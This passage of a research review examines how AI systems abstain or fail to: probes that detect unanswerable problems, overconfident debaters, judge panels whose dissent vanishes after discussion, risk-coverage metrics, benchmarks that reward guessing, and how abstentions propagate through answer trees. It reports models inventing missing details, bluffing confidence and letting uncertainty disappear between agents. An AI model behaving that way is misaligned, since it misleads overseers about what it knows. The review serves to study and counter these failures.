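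In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning of five open models on maths problems that the dataset's makers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a number. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved.

When the models failed, they either invented the missing detail and solved the problem with it, or kept reasoning without progress until they reached the length limit for a reply. The smallest Llama-based model reached the limit on 55.3% of the unanswerable test problems and invented an answer to 27.8%. In an answer tree, these unfinished attempts would look like an exhausted budget, which would hide that the question lacked information.

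Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. The models said "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the circular attempts, and in a notable share of those that had ended in an invented answer. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but the researchers had asked them why it was unanswerable, which told them that it had no answer.

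The probe is better evidence because it had to tell answerable and unanswerable problems apart. It is a linear classifier, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the model into a probability. The researchers trained it on 2,000 pairs of problems, each with one answerable and one unanswerable problem. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. This doesn't prove that the model "knows" the problem is unanswerable in any stronger sense, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

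Their remedy uses the probe during reasoning. If the estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if any step relies on missing information. It can also end the reasoning early. On 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, the results were:

| Model | Abstained when unanswerable, before → after | Correct when answerable, before → after |
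|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

These are large gains for a small loss of accuracy. Most of the abstentions also came with a correct reason. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave one for 53.2% of the unanswerable problems. The instruction was essential, since ending the reasoning early without it increased the share of invented answers. The method also worked on a second set of maths problems, though with smaller gains. Both sets are very different from solvency disputes and closed registers. An overseer can also use a probe only if it has access to the model's internals.

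The wording of the model's reasoning may also provide a signal when the overseer can read it. *SOMA* (2026) describes a method that counts expressions of uncertainty and stops the model when they become unusually frequent.

More recent work supports the idea that models detect gaps without acting on them. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and again found that the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The reasoning models had usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The researchers then trained four small models with a reward that discouraged reasoning past that point, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. All the models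 had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the largest current systems may behave differently.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) proposes making the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it, so that later reasoning cannot override an early doubt. But some gaps in the information only become apparent partway through solving the problem, as the probe's rising accuracy suggests, and a model that decides at the start could miss them.

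### Discussion can remove the signal

Debate seems to offer another source of doubt, because a debater who hears a strong objection should become less confident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this with ten models in 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After each speech, the debaters privately estimated their chance of winning. Each debate has one winner, so these estimates should average 50%.

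The debaters' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with confidence of 75% or more. Models debating copies of themselves also became more confident, even when the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. In that case, their average confidence rose from 50% to 57.1%.

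The estimates are about winning the debate, not being right, and the policy questions had no answer key. But a debater that expects to win has little reason to admit ignorance, so an overseer should not rely on debaters to report that a question is undecidable.

Disagreement within a panel of judges can also disappear once the judges confer. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven language models from different providers judge whether computer programs were correct. They first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six judges' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning, then voted again. Shu calls this debate, though no judge was assigned a side to defend. Shu determined the right answers by running the programs on a full set of tests.

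The main comparison covers the 291 of the 600 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. This leaves out a disproportionate number of contested cases.

| | Before discussion | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Correct majority verdicts | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes split 4 to 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Discussion corrected two of the panel's verdicts and made none wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. Individual votes probably became more accurate. In a slightly larger group of programs, 96.3% of the changed votes moved toward the majority of the other judges, and the majority was usually right. But when the majority was wrong, the dissenters who had been right mostly switched to its answer. The panel made 24 errors before discussion, eight of them unanimous, and 22 by the third round, all unanimous.

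Shu describes this as the loss of a warning that had flagged two-thirds of the errors, but for these 291 programs that overstates how useful the warning was. About 60% of the initial votes were split, so a split vote was wrong only slightly more often than a unanimous one (9% against 7%). Close votes were much more informative. Across all 600 programs, the initial majority was right 65.3% of the time when the vote was 4 to 3, and 85.5% of the time otherwise. An overseer could sensibly abstain on those close votes, but discussion eliminated almost all of them.

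Persuasion explains little of the increase in unanimity after discussion. On 280 programs, asking each judge to look again without seeing any other verdict raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%, about 80% of the increase produced by full discussion. Showing the judges one another's verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of that full-discussion increase. When Shu showed the judges random verdicts instead, 89.5% of the changed votes moved toward the majority of those verdicts.

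The excerpts were at most 400 characters long, and many of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so fuller arguments or stronger judges might change the result. In a smaller test on maths problems, unanimous errors also rose, from one to seven out of 141, after a single round. An overseer who wants to abstain when the vote is close should therefore record the votes before the judges reconsider or see one another's verdicts.

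## What happens to measured accuracy when abstentions are left out?

In the first votes that Shu collected from seven judges, the majority was right on 82.2% of all 600 programs. If an overseer abstained on the 98 programs where the judges split 4 to 3, and those programs were left out, measured accuracy would rise to 85.5%, although no verdict would have changed. The overseer would also have discarded about 64 correct verdicts, so it would have answered only about 71.5% of the 600 programs correctly.

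One could call either 85.5% or 71.5% the overseer's accuracy. The two figures measure different things, and a reader who sees only one can't calculate the other.

### Coverage and two kinds of accuracy

Let c be the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong answers and u the number of abstentions. Then:

- coverage = (c + w) / (c + w + u)
- selective accuracy = c / (c + w)
- overall accuracy = c / (c + w + u)

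Overall accuracy is coverage (the share of questions answered) multiplied by selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). Replacing an answer with an abstention cannot raise overall accuracy, because it removes either a correct answer or an error, and an abstention also counts as not correct. It does raise selective accuracy whenever the removed answer was wrong.

Consider two systems that each face the same 100 questions, all of which have answers:

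| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| System B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 90% | 45% |

B looks better than A by one measure and far worse by the other. If B had answered every question, it would have kept its 45 correct answers, and its accuracy would have been between 45%, if it got all 50 skipped questions wrong, and 95%, if it got them all right. B's results don't narrow that range. B would match A if it got 35 of the 50 right, and whether it could do that depends on why it abstained. It would score near the bottom of the range if it knew nothing about those questions, and might score near the top if it was overcautious.

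B's selective accuracy is also uncertain because it is based on only 50 answers. With 45 correct, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which includes A's 80%.

### Comparing the systems at the same coverage

B chose which 50 questions to answer, while A had to answer all of them, easy and hard. A fair comparison of their accuracy would score only A's 50 most confident answers.

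A's results might then look very different, depending on how good its confidence is. Here are two possibilities, both consistent with 80 correct answers out of 100:

| A's most confident answers | Correct, if confidence is informative | Correct, if confidence is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 (96%) | 20 (80%) |
| 50 | 47 (94%) | 40 (80%) |
| 75 | 66 (88%) | 60 (80%) |
| 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

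In the first case, A exceeds B's 90% accuracy at the same coverage and can also answer the other 50 questions when needed. B's apparent advantage came entirely from abstaining. In the second case, B is better at this coverage because, unlike A, it can identify which of its answers are reliable.

Plotting the error rate at each level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Formally, if the system answers only when its confidence is at least τ, then:

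- coverage(τ) = answers with confidence of at least τ / all questions
- risk(τ) = wrong answers with confidence of at least τ / answers with confidence of at least τ

Risk is 1 minus selective accuracy, so A's curve in the first case passes through 6% risk at 50% coverage and 20% risk at full coverage. B's published results give only one point, 10% risk at 50% coverage. Extending B's curve to higher coverage would require its best guesses on the questions it declined. *Knowing When Not to Answer* credits Ran El-Yaniv (2010) with formalising the trade-off between risk and coverage.

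Any of the signals from the previous section can supply the ranking, though some are coarse. A panel of seven judges has four possible margins (7–0, 6–1, 5–2 and 4–3), so its curve has only four points. Two systems' curves can also cross, in which case neither system is always more accurate. One may do better when it answers a tenth of the questions, and the other when it answers nearly all of them.

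### Putting a price on errors

Choosing a point on the curve requires a view about how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs L points. If the answerer's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero:

- p − (1 − p)L > 0
- p(1 + L) > L
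- p > L / (1 + L)

If the right-hand side is t, then L = t / (1 − t). So a rule that awards 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t / (1 − t) for an error makes answering worthwhile exactly when confidence exceeds t.

C. K. Chow, who worked on character-reading machines, derived the underlying reject rule in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. In a simple version, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty, d. The machine should reject a character if its chance of misreading it is greater than d, so it should accept a reading only if its confidence is at least 1 − d.

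Applied to the two systems, the rule gives these totals:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 2⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 0 |

A's total is 80 − 20L and B's is 45 − 5L, so B scores higher only if L is above 7/3, which means t is above 0.70. The 0.70 comes from the difference between their answers. A gives 50 more answers than B, with 35 more right and 15 more wrong, so the extra answers are, on balance, 70% accurate and worth having if 70% is good enough.

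At t = 0.9, B scores the same as a system that never answers. In general, a system scores above zero only if its selective accuracy is above t.

These totals assume that A answers every question whatever the penalty. If A's confidence is informative, as in the first column of the earlier table, and A is given t = 0.75, it would answer only the 75 questions it is most confident about. It would get 66 right and 9 wrong, scoring 39 against B's 30. At t = 0.9, it would answer 50 and score 20 against B's 0. B's higher score above t = 0.70 therefore reflects how A behaved in this test, and A might outscore B if it were given the scoring rule.

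The rule also doesn't work when an answerer misjudges its chances of being right. If a system assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

The buyer in the supplier example could work out t from the contract. If wrongly trusting an insolvent supplier costs nine times what correctly trusting a solvent one gains, and walking away costs nothing, the buyer wants t = 0.9. Choosing t is harder in most cases. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is much less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of a lift, so no single penalty suits every question.

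### Why ordinary benchmarks reward guessing

Setting t to 0 removes the penalty for errors, as most benchmarks do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier version of the argument, showing that under such scoring abstaining is never the best response, whatever the answerer believes. An abstention scores 0, while even a wild guess has some chance of scoring 1. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is above 0.

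"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine grade every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Language models grade several of the ten benchmarks and sometimes accept a confident wrong answer, which further rewards bluffing.

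OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives a real case of A and B. The two models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | about 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | about 46% |

o4-mini's overall accuracy is 2 points higher than the newer model's, but it makes almost three times as many errors. Under the threshold rule, the newer model scores higher when t is above about 0.04, so almost anyone who minds errors should prefer it. At t = 0.5, both models score below zero, so an overseer who needed answers that were more likely right than wrong would have done better to use neither on these questions, at least with their default behaviour.

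Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in a similar way. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, when the formula gives 3.) Stating the penalty gives the model a basis it would otherwise lack for deciding when to guess, so the same model can do well at every threshold. Asking the same questions at several thresholds also traces a risk-coverage curve from the model's behaviour, without asking it for a confidence score.

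The 2026 version recommends an easier-to-explain variant in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t, and an error earns 0. With t = 0.75, a system should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The two rules always rank systems the same way, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the second rule into the first.

Kalai and colleagues also tested how a simple safeguard affects the metrics. Each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then checked whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer, and if not, it abstained. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced overall accuracy. The drop in accuracy is almost guaranteed, because the safeguard can remove answers but cannot correct them. A developer who selects systems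 by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues report that stating the scoring rule in the question creates an incentive to adopt the safeguard.

### How far does the argument go?

Later papers have mostly extended the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies it to the reward models used in training. Human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so reward models that learn from them can penalise abstention even when no benchmark is involved. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) accepts the point about benchmarks and cites a similar claim that training on human feedback rewards sounding sure over having good grounds. In debate, a judge with the same preference would favour the debater who never admits ignorance.

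The mathematical claim is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of models' actual behaviour it explains. A benchmark score affects models only by influencing what developers train for and which models they release, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The SimpleQA example is slight evidence against the explanation, because OpenAI released a model that abstains on half the questions even though it scored lower on accuracy. The argument is strongest where developers use right-or-wrong grading as the training reward, because the incentive then acts on the model directly. The finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that reasoning training makes abstention worse fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

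Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude. It treats a date off by a day like one off by a century, and has no category for a reply that is vague but true, such as "sometime in autumn". They defend it as better than using only two categories.

### Excluded questions are rarely a random sample

A system that abstains sensibly does so on the questions it finds hard. The better it is at this, the more its selective accuracy overestimates how it would do on the questions it skipped. If abstentions fell on questions at random, selective accuracy would be a fair estimate of accuracy on all questions, and B would score about 90% if it had to answer all 100.

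Technical failures can have the same effect even when nobody chose to abstain. In Shu's experiment, unreadable verdicts reduced the 600 programs to 323 after one round of discussion, 300 after two and 291 after three. The programs lost in the first round were very different from those that stayed:

| First vote, before discussion | Remained (323) | Dropped out (277) |
|---|---|---|
| Split 4 to 3 | 3.7% | 31.1% |
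| Unanimous | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Majority correct | 92.0% | 70.8% |

Counting only the remaining programs overstates the panel's initial accuracy, giving 92.0% instead of the 82.2% measured on all 600. The dropped programs can also exaggerate the effect of discussion. Unanimity appears to rise by almost 69 points, from 25.0% among all 600 programs before discussion to 93.8% among the remaining programs after one round. When the same 323 programs are compared before and after, the rise is about 55 points. Shu avoided this mistake by following a fixed set of programs.

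One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses, so the pattern may reflect one unreliable model more than judges in general. Shu says that far fewer programs drop out without that judge, yet the published count of programs that last through every round rises only from 291 to 298. In the smaller panel, unanimity still rises from 55.4% to 95.3% after one round.

Deliberate abstentions have a similar effect in a study of judges that grade work against a list of criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings on 5,003 pairs, each consisting of one piece of work and one criterion. The headline accuracies generally exclude abstentions and failed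 requests from the denominator, so they can refer to different sets of pairs for different judges.

The effect is visible in two versions of a decision model called Jev. The first, Choice, can reply that it cannot assess a criterion. The second, Score, must always pick a level. On the graded criteria for 25 conversations between a user and a chatbot, the results were:

| | Choice | Score | Score's lead |
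|---|---|---|---|
| Each on the pairs it answered | 48.6% | 51.6% | 3.0 points |
| Both on the pairs that both answered | 48.6% | about 55.8% | 7.2 points |

Score answered every pair, so the second row removes only the pairs on which Choice abstained. Score is more accurate without them, which means they were harder than average for Score too. Counting them for Score but not for Choice hides more than half of Choice's disadvantage. Rao and Callison-Burch rightly base their main conclusions on paired comparisons like the second row.

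Not all of those abstentions were failures to judge. Choice answered the criterion about recovering from errors for only 8 of the 25 conversations. Some human raters also marked that criterion as not applicable, presumably because the chatbot had made no error to recover from. A count of abstentions doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the judge was unsure.

How empty replies are recorded can also affect measured accuracy. One of the language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, returned nine empty replies. The researchers left out the six on graded criteria. The software recorded the other three, on yes-or-no criteria, as "not met", so they counted as verdicts and could be scored as correct. Nine replies out of 5,003 hardly change anything, but in Shu's experiment, where almost half the programs disappeared in one round, a choice like this could decide the result.

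### When "unknown" is the right answer

Overall accuracy is also flawed because it counts every abstention as a failure. That is fair for A and B, whose questions all have answers. But if the court records are closed, the best possible answer to a question about the supplier's lawsuits is "unknown".

A test set with known answers can deal with this by scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as Ren and colleagues did for LatWeave. *Knowing When Not to Answer* defines one measure for each group. The first is the share of answerable questions that the system answers correctly, with abstentions counting against it. The second is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. The exam questions show why both are necessary. These results come from prompts that did not warn the models about wrong answers:

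| System | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: abstained | Abstained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checker | 38.2% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 68.3% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 with a checker | 53.6% | 61.7% | 40.1% |

The checker is a second copy of the model that can replace an answer with "I don't know". If the two groups of questions are weighted equally, adding the checker to Claude raises the share of appropriate replies from about 31% to about 61%. Overall accuracy, which gives no credit for the abstentions, falls from about 30% to about 19%, so an overseer who saw only accuracy would remove the checker.

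Whether that would be a mistake depends on what share of questions the overseer expects to be unanswerable. If one question in twenty were unanswerable, instead of about half, Claude alone would reply appropriately about 58% of the time and Claude with the checker about 40%. In a real answer tree, nobody knows this share in advance.

### What to publish with an accuracy figure

A published result should therefore include several things:

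- **The counts of correct, wrong and abstained replies.** A reader can use them to calculate coverage, both kinds of accuracy and the score at any threshold. "90% accurate" could mean 45 out of 50 or 9 out of 10, with any number of abstentions. Technical failures need a separate count, and so do unanswerable questions where the test set identifies them.
- **Coverage, next to every selective accuracy.** Since instructions alone can change how often a model abstains, the wording of the prompt belongs here too.
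- **A risk-coverage curve.** If the system gives no confidence score, results at a few stated thresholds can take its place.
- **Comparisons on the same items.** For two systems that both abstain, this means the questions that both answered, along with how many questions that leaves out and how the systems did on them where this is known.

For the two systems above, such a comparison might show that B answered 50 of 100 questions and got 45 right, while A got 46 of those same 50 right and 47 of the 50 answers it was most confident about. Comparing the systems on the same 50 questions tests which one answers them more accurately. Letting each system choose its own 50 also tests how well it judges when to answer. A system can do better on one comparison and worse on the other, and the second should matter more to an overseer who plans to act on abstentions.

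## How do errors and abstentions add up in a tree of answers?

Coverage and accuracy behave differently in an answer tree than they do for a single question, because the root answer can depend on dozens of sub-answers. Suppose the supplier's solvency depends on its total debt, which consists of 20 loans. The overseer asks for each balance separately and adds them up. The overseer can't compute the total if even one balance is missing, and one wrong balance makes the total wrong too (ignoring the small chance that two errors cancel out).

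Each balance comes back correct with probability c, wrong with probability w, or as an abstention with probability a, and the three add up to 1. Assume for now that the sub-answers are independent, so the way one turns out doesn't change the chances for the others. The probabilities then multiply. For a root that needs n steps:

- P(root answered) = (c + w)^n
- P(root answered correctly) = c^n
- P(root answered wrongly) = (c + w)^n − c^n
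- P(root unresolved) = 1 − (c + w)^n
- selective accuracy = c^n / (c + w)^n = (c / (c + w))^n

With c = 0.95, w = 0.01 and a = 0.04, the results are:

| Steps | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 4% | 18% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 34% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 8% | 56% | 81% |
| 50 | 8% | 5% | 87% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% | 98% | 35% |

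So an answerer that abstains on one loan in 25 leaves more than half of the 20-loan totals unresolved. The share of all questions that get a wrong total peaks at about 22 steps and then falls, but only because the system answers so few questions. At 100 steps, it produces a total less than 2% of the time, and nearly two-thirds of those totals are wrong.

Trees reach such sizes quickly. Splitting every question into three, three times over, gives 27 questions at the bottom and 13 steps that combine the replies. If each of those 40 steps is as reliable as a loan balance, the root gets an answer about 20% of the time, and about a third of those answers are wrong.

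### What the abstentions achieve

Suppose a second system gives the same correct answers but guesses wrongly wherever the first one abstains. Its c is still 0.95, but its w is 0.05 and its a is 0. Over 20 steps, it gets 36% of the totals right and 64% wrong. The first system also gets 36% right, but only 8% wrong, because it abstains on the other 56%.

Abstention compares less favourably if some of the guesses would have been right. If half of them were, c would rise to 0.97, and the guessing system would get 54% of the totals right and 46% wrong. But only a third of its answers on the roots that the cautious system leaves unresolved would be correct. Each guess has an even chance of being right, but a tree with one gap often has a second gap or an error elsewhere. By the scoring rule from the previous section, these extra answers are worth having only if 33% accuracy is good enough.

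The formula for correct answers doesn't strictly require the steps to be independent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove a version of it for a system that keeps an intermediate result only if it passes a check. The proof requires only that the check's rejection rate, and the error rate among the results it accepts, stay below fixed limits whenever everything up to that point is correct. The chance of a fully correct chain is then at least the product, however the steps depend on one another.

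Under their theorem, the error rate among accepted results must be below about 0.53% to guarantee that 90% of 20-step chains are correct. In the loan example, that rate is 0.01/0.96, or 1.04%. Retrying the abstentions would not lower that error rate, so it could raise the guaranteed share of correct totals toward 81% but not past it. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on eight reasoning models, but with different procedures that did not directly test the theorem.

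### All must hold, or one is enough

Yes-or-no conditions behave differently from loan balances, because under Kleene's tables a single "no" settles an AND even if other parts are unknown. In an OR, a single "yes" does the same. Suppose the buyer has 20 conditions that the supplier must all meet. It also has a list of 20 possible guarantors, any one of which could cover its deposit. If the answerer is right 95% of the time, wrong 1% and abstains 4% on every sub-question, the root answers are:

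| Structure | The facts | Root "yes" | Root "no" | Root "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 must hold | All 20 hold | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| All 20 must hold | One fails | 0.4% | 96% | 4% |
| One of 20 is enough | One holds | 96% | 0.4% | 4% |
| One of 20 is enough | None holds | 18% | 36% | 46% |

An AND rarely approves a bad supplier but often fails to approve a good one. An OR nearly always finds a guarantor if there is one, but it also wrongly reports one 18% of the time when there is none, because a single false "yes" is enough. Abstentions cause the most harm when the root answer needs every reply, as it does when approving a good supplier or establishing that no guarantor exists.

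Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study the same trade-off in reviews where a person checks a model's claim piece by piece. Each extra check makes it more likely that a false claim is caught, but also that a true one is rejected. If each check misses a false claim half the time and rejects a true one 5% of the time, five checks let through 3% of false claims and pass 77% of true ones. Ten checks let through 0.1% of false claims but pass only 60% of true ones.

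### Shared causes of failure

Sub-answers are rarely independent in practice. All 20 loan balances might come from the same bank's website, and if the site is down, all 20 are missing at once. A shared cause like this has opposite effects on the two structures:

| | Independent abstentions | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 balances answered | 44% | 96% |
| At least one of three sources for a balance answers | 99.99% | 96% |

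When every step has to succeed, it is better for failures to happen together, because they then spoil one tree in 25 completely instead of spoiling most trees a little. But when one success is enough, shared failures remove the benefit of having alternatives, so three sources that all copy the same register are no more reliable than one.

If we don't know how the steps depend on each other, we can't multiply their probabilities to get the chance that all of them hold. We can only calculate a range. The chance is at most the lowest individual probability, and at least the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of steps, or zero if that is negative. For three steps at 90%, the range is 70% to 90%, and the product, 73%, is near the bottom. For 20 steps at 95%, the range is 0% to 95%. Zero is possible because each step could fail in a different 5% of cases, leaving no case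 in which all 20 hold.

One measurement suggests that dependence between consecutive steps can have little effect on the chance that a chain contains no error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models tracking a changing state made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. If those rates held throughout a 20-step chain, about 53% of chains would contain no error, compared with 51% if the steps were independent and had the same average error rate.

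Shared errors are more of a problem when the overseer relies on alternative answers to expose them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option far more often than the one-in-three rate expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, so replacing a weak checker with a strong one may bring less independence than the overseer hopes.

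In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A right answer among the alternatives is enough only if the overseer can recognise it.

Voting works much better when errors are scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. At an error rate of 1% per move, the first error would be expected after about 100 moves. The system requested each move separately and kept sampling until one move was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is wrong one time in a thousand and the votes are independent,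 this rule picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves.

Even so, the votes were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. The researchers found many more such moves when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies, which in effect forces the model to abstain, reduced these double errors. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle is also an easy case, because the prompt contained the strategy and each move had one right answer.

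Answering sub-questions separately can remove some shared causes of error. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer sub-questions in separate contexts, without seeing the original question. Misleading hints in the original prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with this method and by 11.3 points with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But without such hints, this method was less accurate than step-by-step reasoning (81.8% against 86.0%).

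Separate contexts don't help when several branches reuse one sub-answer. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse business data, distinguishes errors that stay within one question from errors that carry over to other questions. A single wrong result spoiled many of the later answers that relied on it, but some were unaffected because they used a correct part of the result. In the supplier's tree, a wrong figure for total assets could spoil the answers about solvency, credit limits and insurance. It would be a mistake to count those as three independent errors, or to count three agreeing answers that rely on the same figure as independent support.

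### When the parent drops an "unknown"

So far, every "unknown" has reached the root. But whoever combines the sub-answers may leave out the unresolved ones, or treat them as "no". Take the 20 conditions again:

| Treatment of "unknown" | All 20 hold: yes / no / unknown | One fails: wrongly "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it up | 36% / 18% / 46% | 0.4% |
| Drop it | 82% / 18% / 0% | 4.1% |
| Read it as "no" | 36% / 64% / 0% | 0.4% |

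Dropping an "unknown" has the same effect as treating it as "yes" in an AND and as "no" in an OR. In the original supplier example, the licence is confirmed and the other two conditions are unresolved, so a parent that drops the two unknowns reports that the supplier meets every condition.

Dropping "unknown" answers also looks good in tests. If half the suppliers meet all 20 conditions and half fail one, overall accuracy is 89% with dropping, 68% with reading "unknown" as "no" and 66% with passing "unknown" up the tree. A developer who goes by overall accuracy would pick dropping, which wrongly approves about eleven times as many suppliers as either of the other rules.

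The 4.1% figure also depends on the answerer being equally likely to abstain on true and false conditions. A supplier facing a lawsuit has more reason than others to have the records sealed. If the answerer abstained half the time on the condition that fails, dropping abstentions would approve 42% of the failing suppliers.

Reading "unknown" as "no" is safer in an AND, as long as the question is worded so that a "no" counts against the supplier. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives two examples in which a default "no" misleads. A system may treat a facility as having no capacity because a database timed out, or rule out an outage because monitoring data is unreachable. The paper proposes that software record whether a lookup succeeded but found nothing, failed, or returned out-of-date information, and never turn the first two into a default "zero" or "no".

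*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents treat an empty reply from a tool as data, and work by Sethi and colleagues in which an explicit error message stopped models from making up results. This remedy works only if the tool can detect its own failure. A search engine generally can't, because it returns its best matches even when none of them contains the answer.

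An "unknown" can also get lost without anyone deciding to drop it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that makes an uncertain choice about which founder a question refers to, then compares two dates. The next component receives a fluent, confident comparison that doesn't mention the uncertainty. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also catalogues failures in which one agent had a relevant result that never reached the agents that needed it.

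Passing uncertainty up the tree seems to improve accuracy. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model that directs several others also received measures of how much their sampled replies varied in meaning. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several reasoning steps, rose from 70% to 78%, and gains were larger where the system had started less accurate.

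Some protocols deliberately count an undecided result as "no". In the reviews that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a claim counts as rejected if the checks run out before there is enough evidence for it. This protects the person from accepting false claims, but a rejection may mean either that a check failed or that the checks ran out.

### Ought's film reviews

The best-known attempt to judge a tree of arguments piece by piece also had no "unknown" answer. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide reasoning between people, published it in 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. All the participants were human. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The claim had to be fairly clear-cut, with a chance of being true of either 90% or more, or 10% or less. The expert supported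 the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

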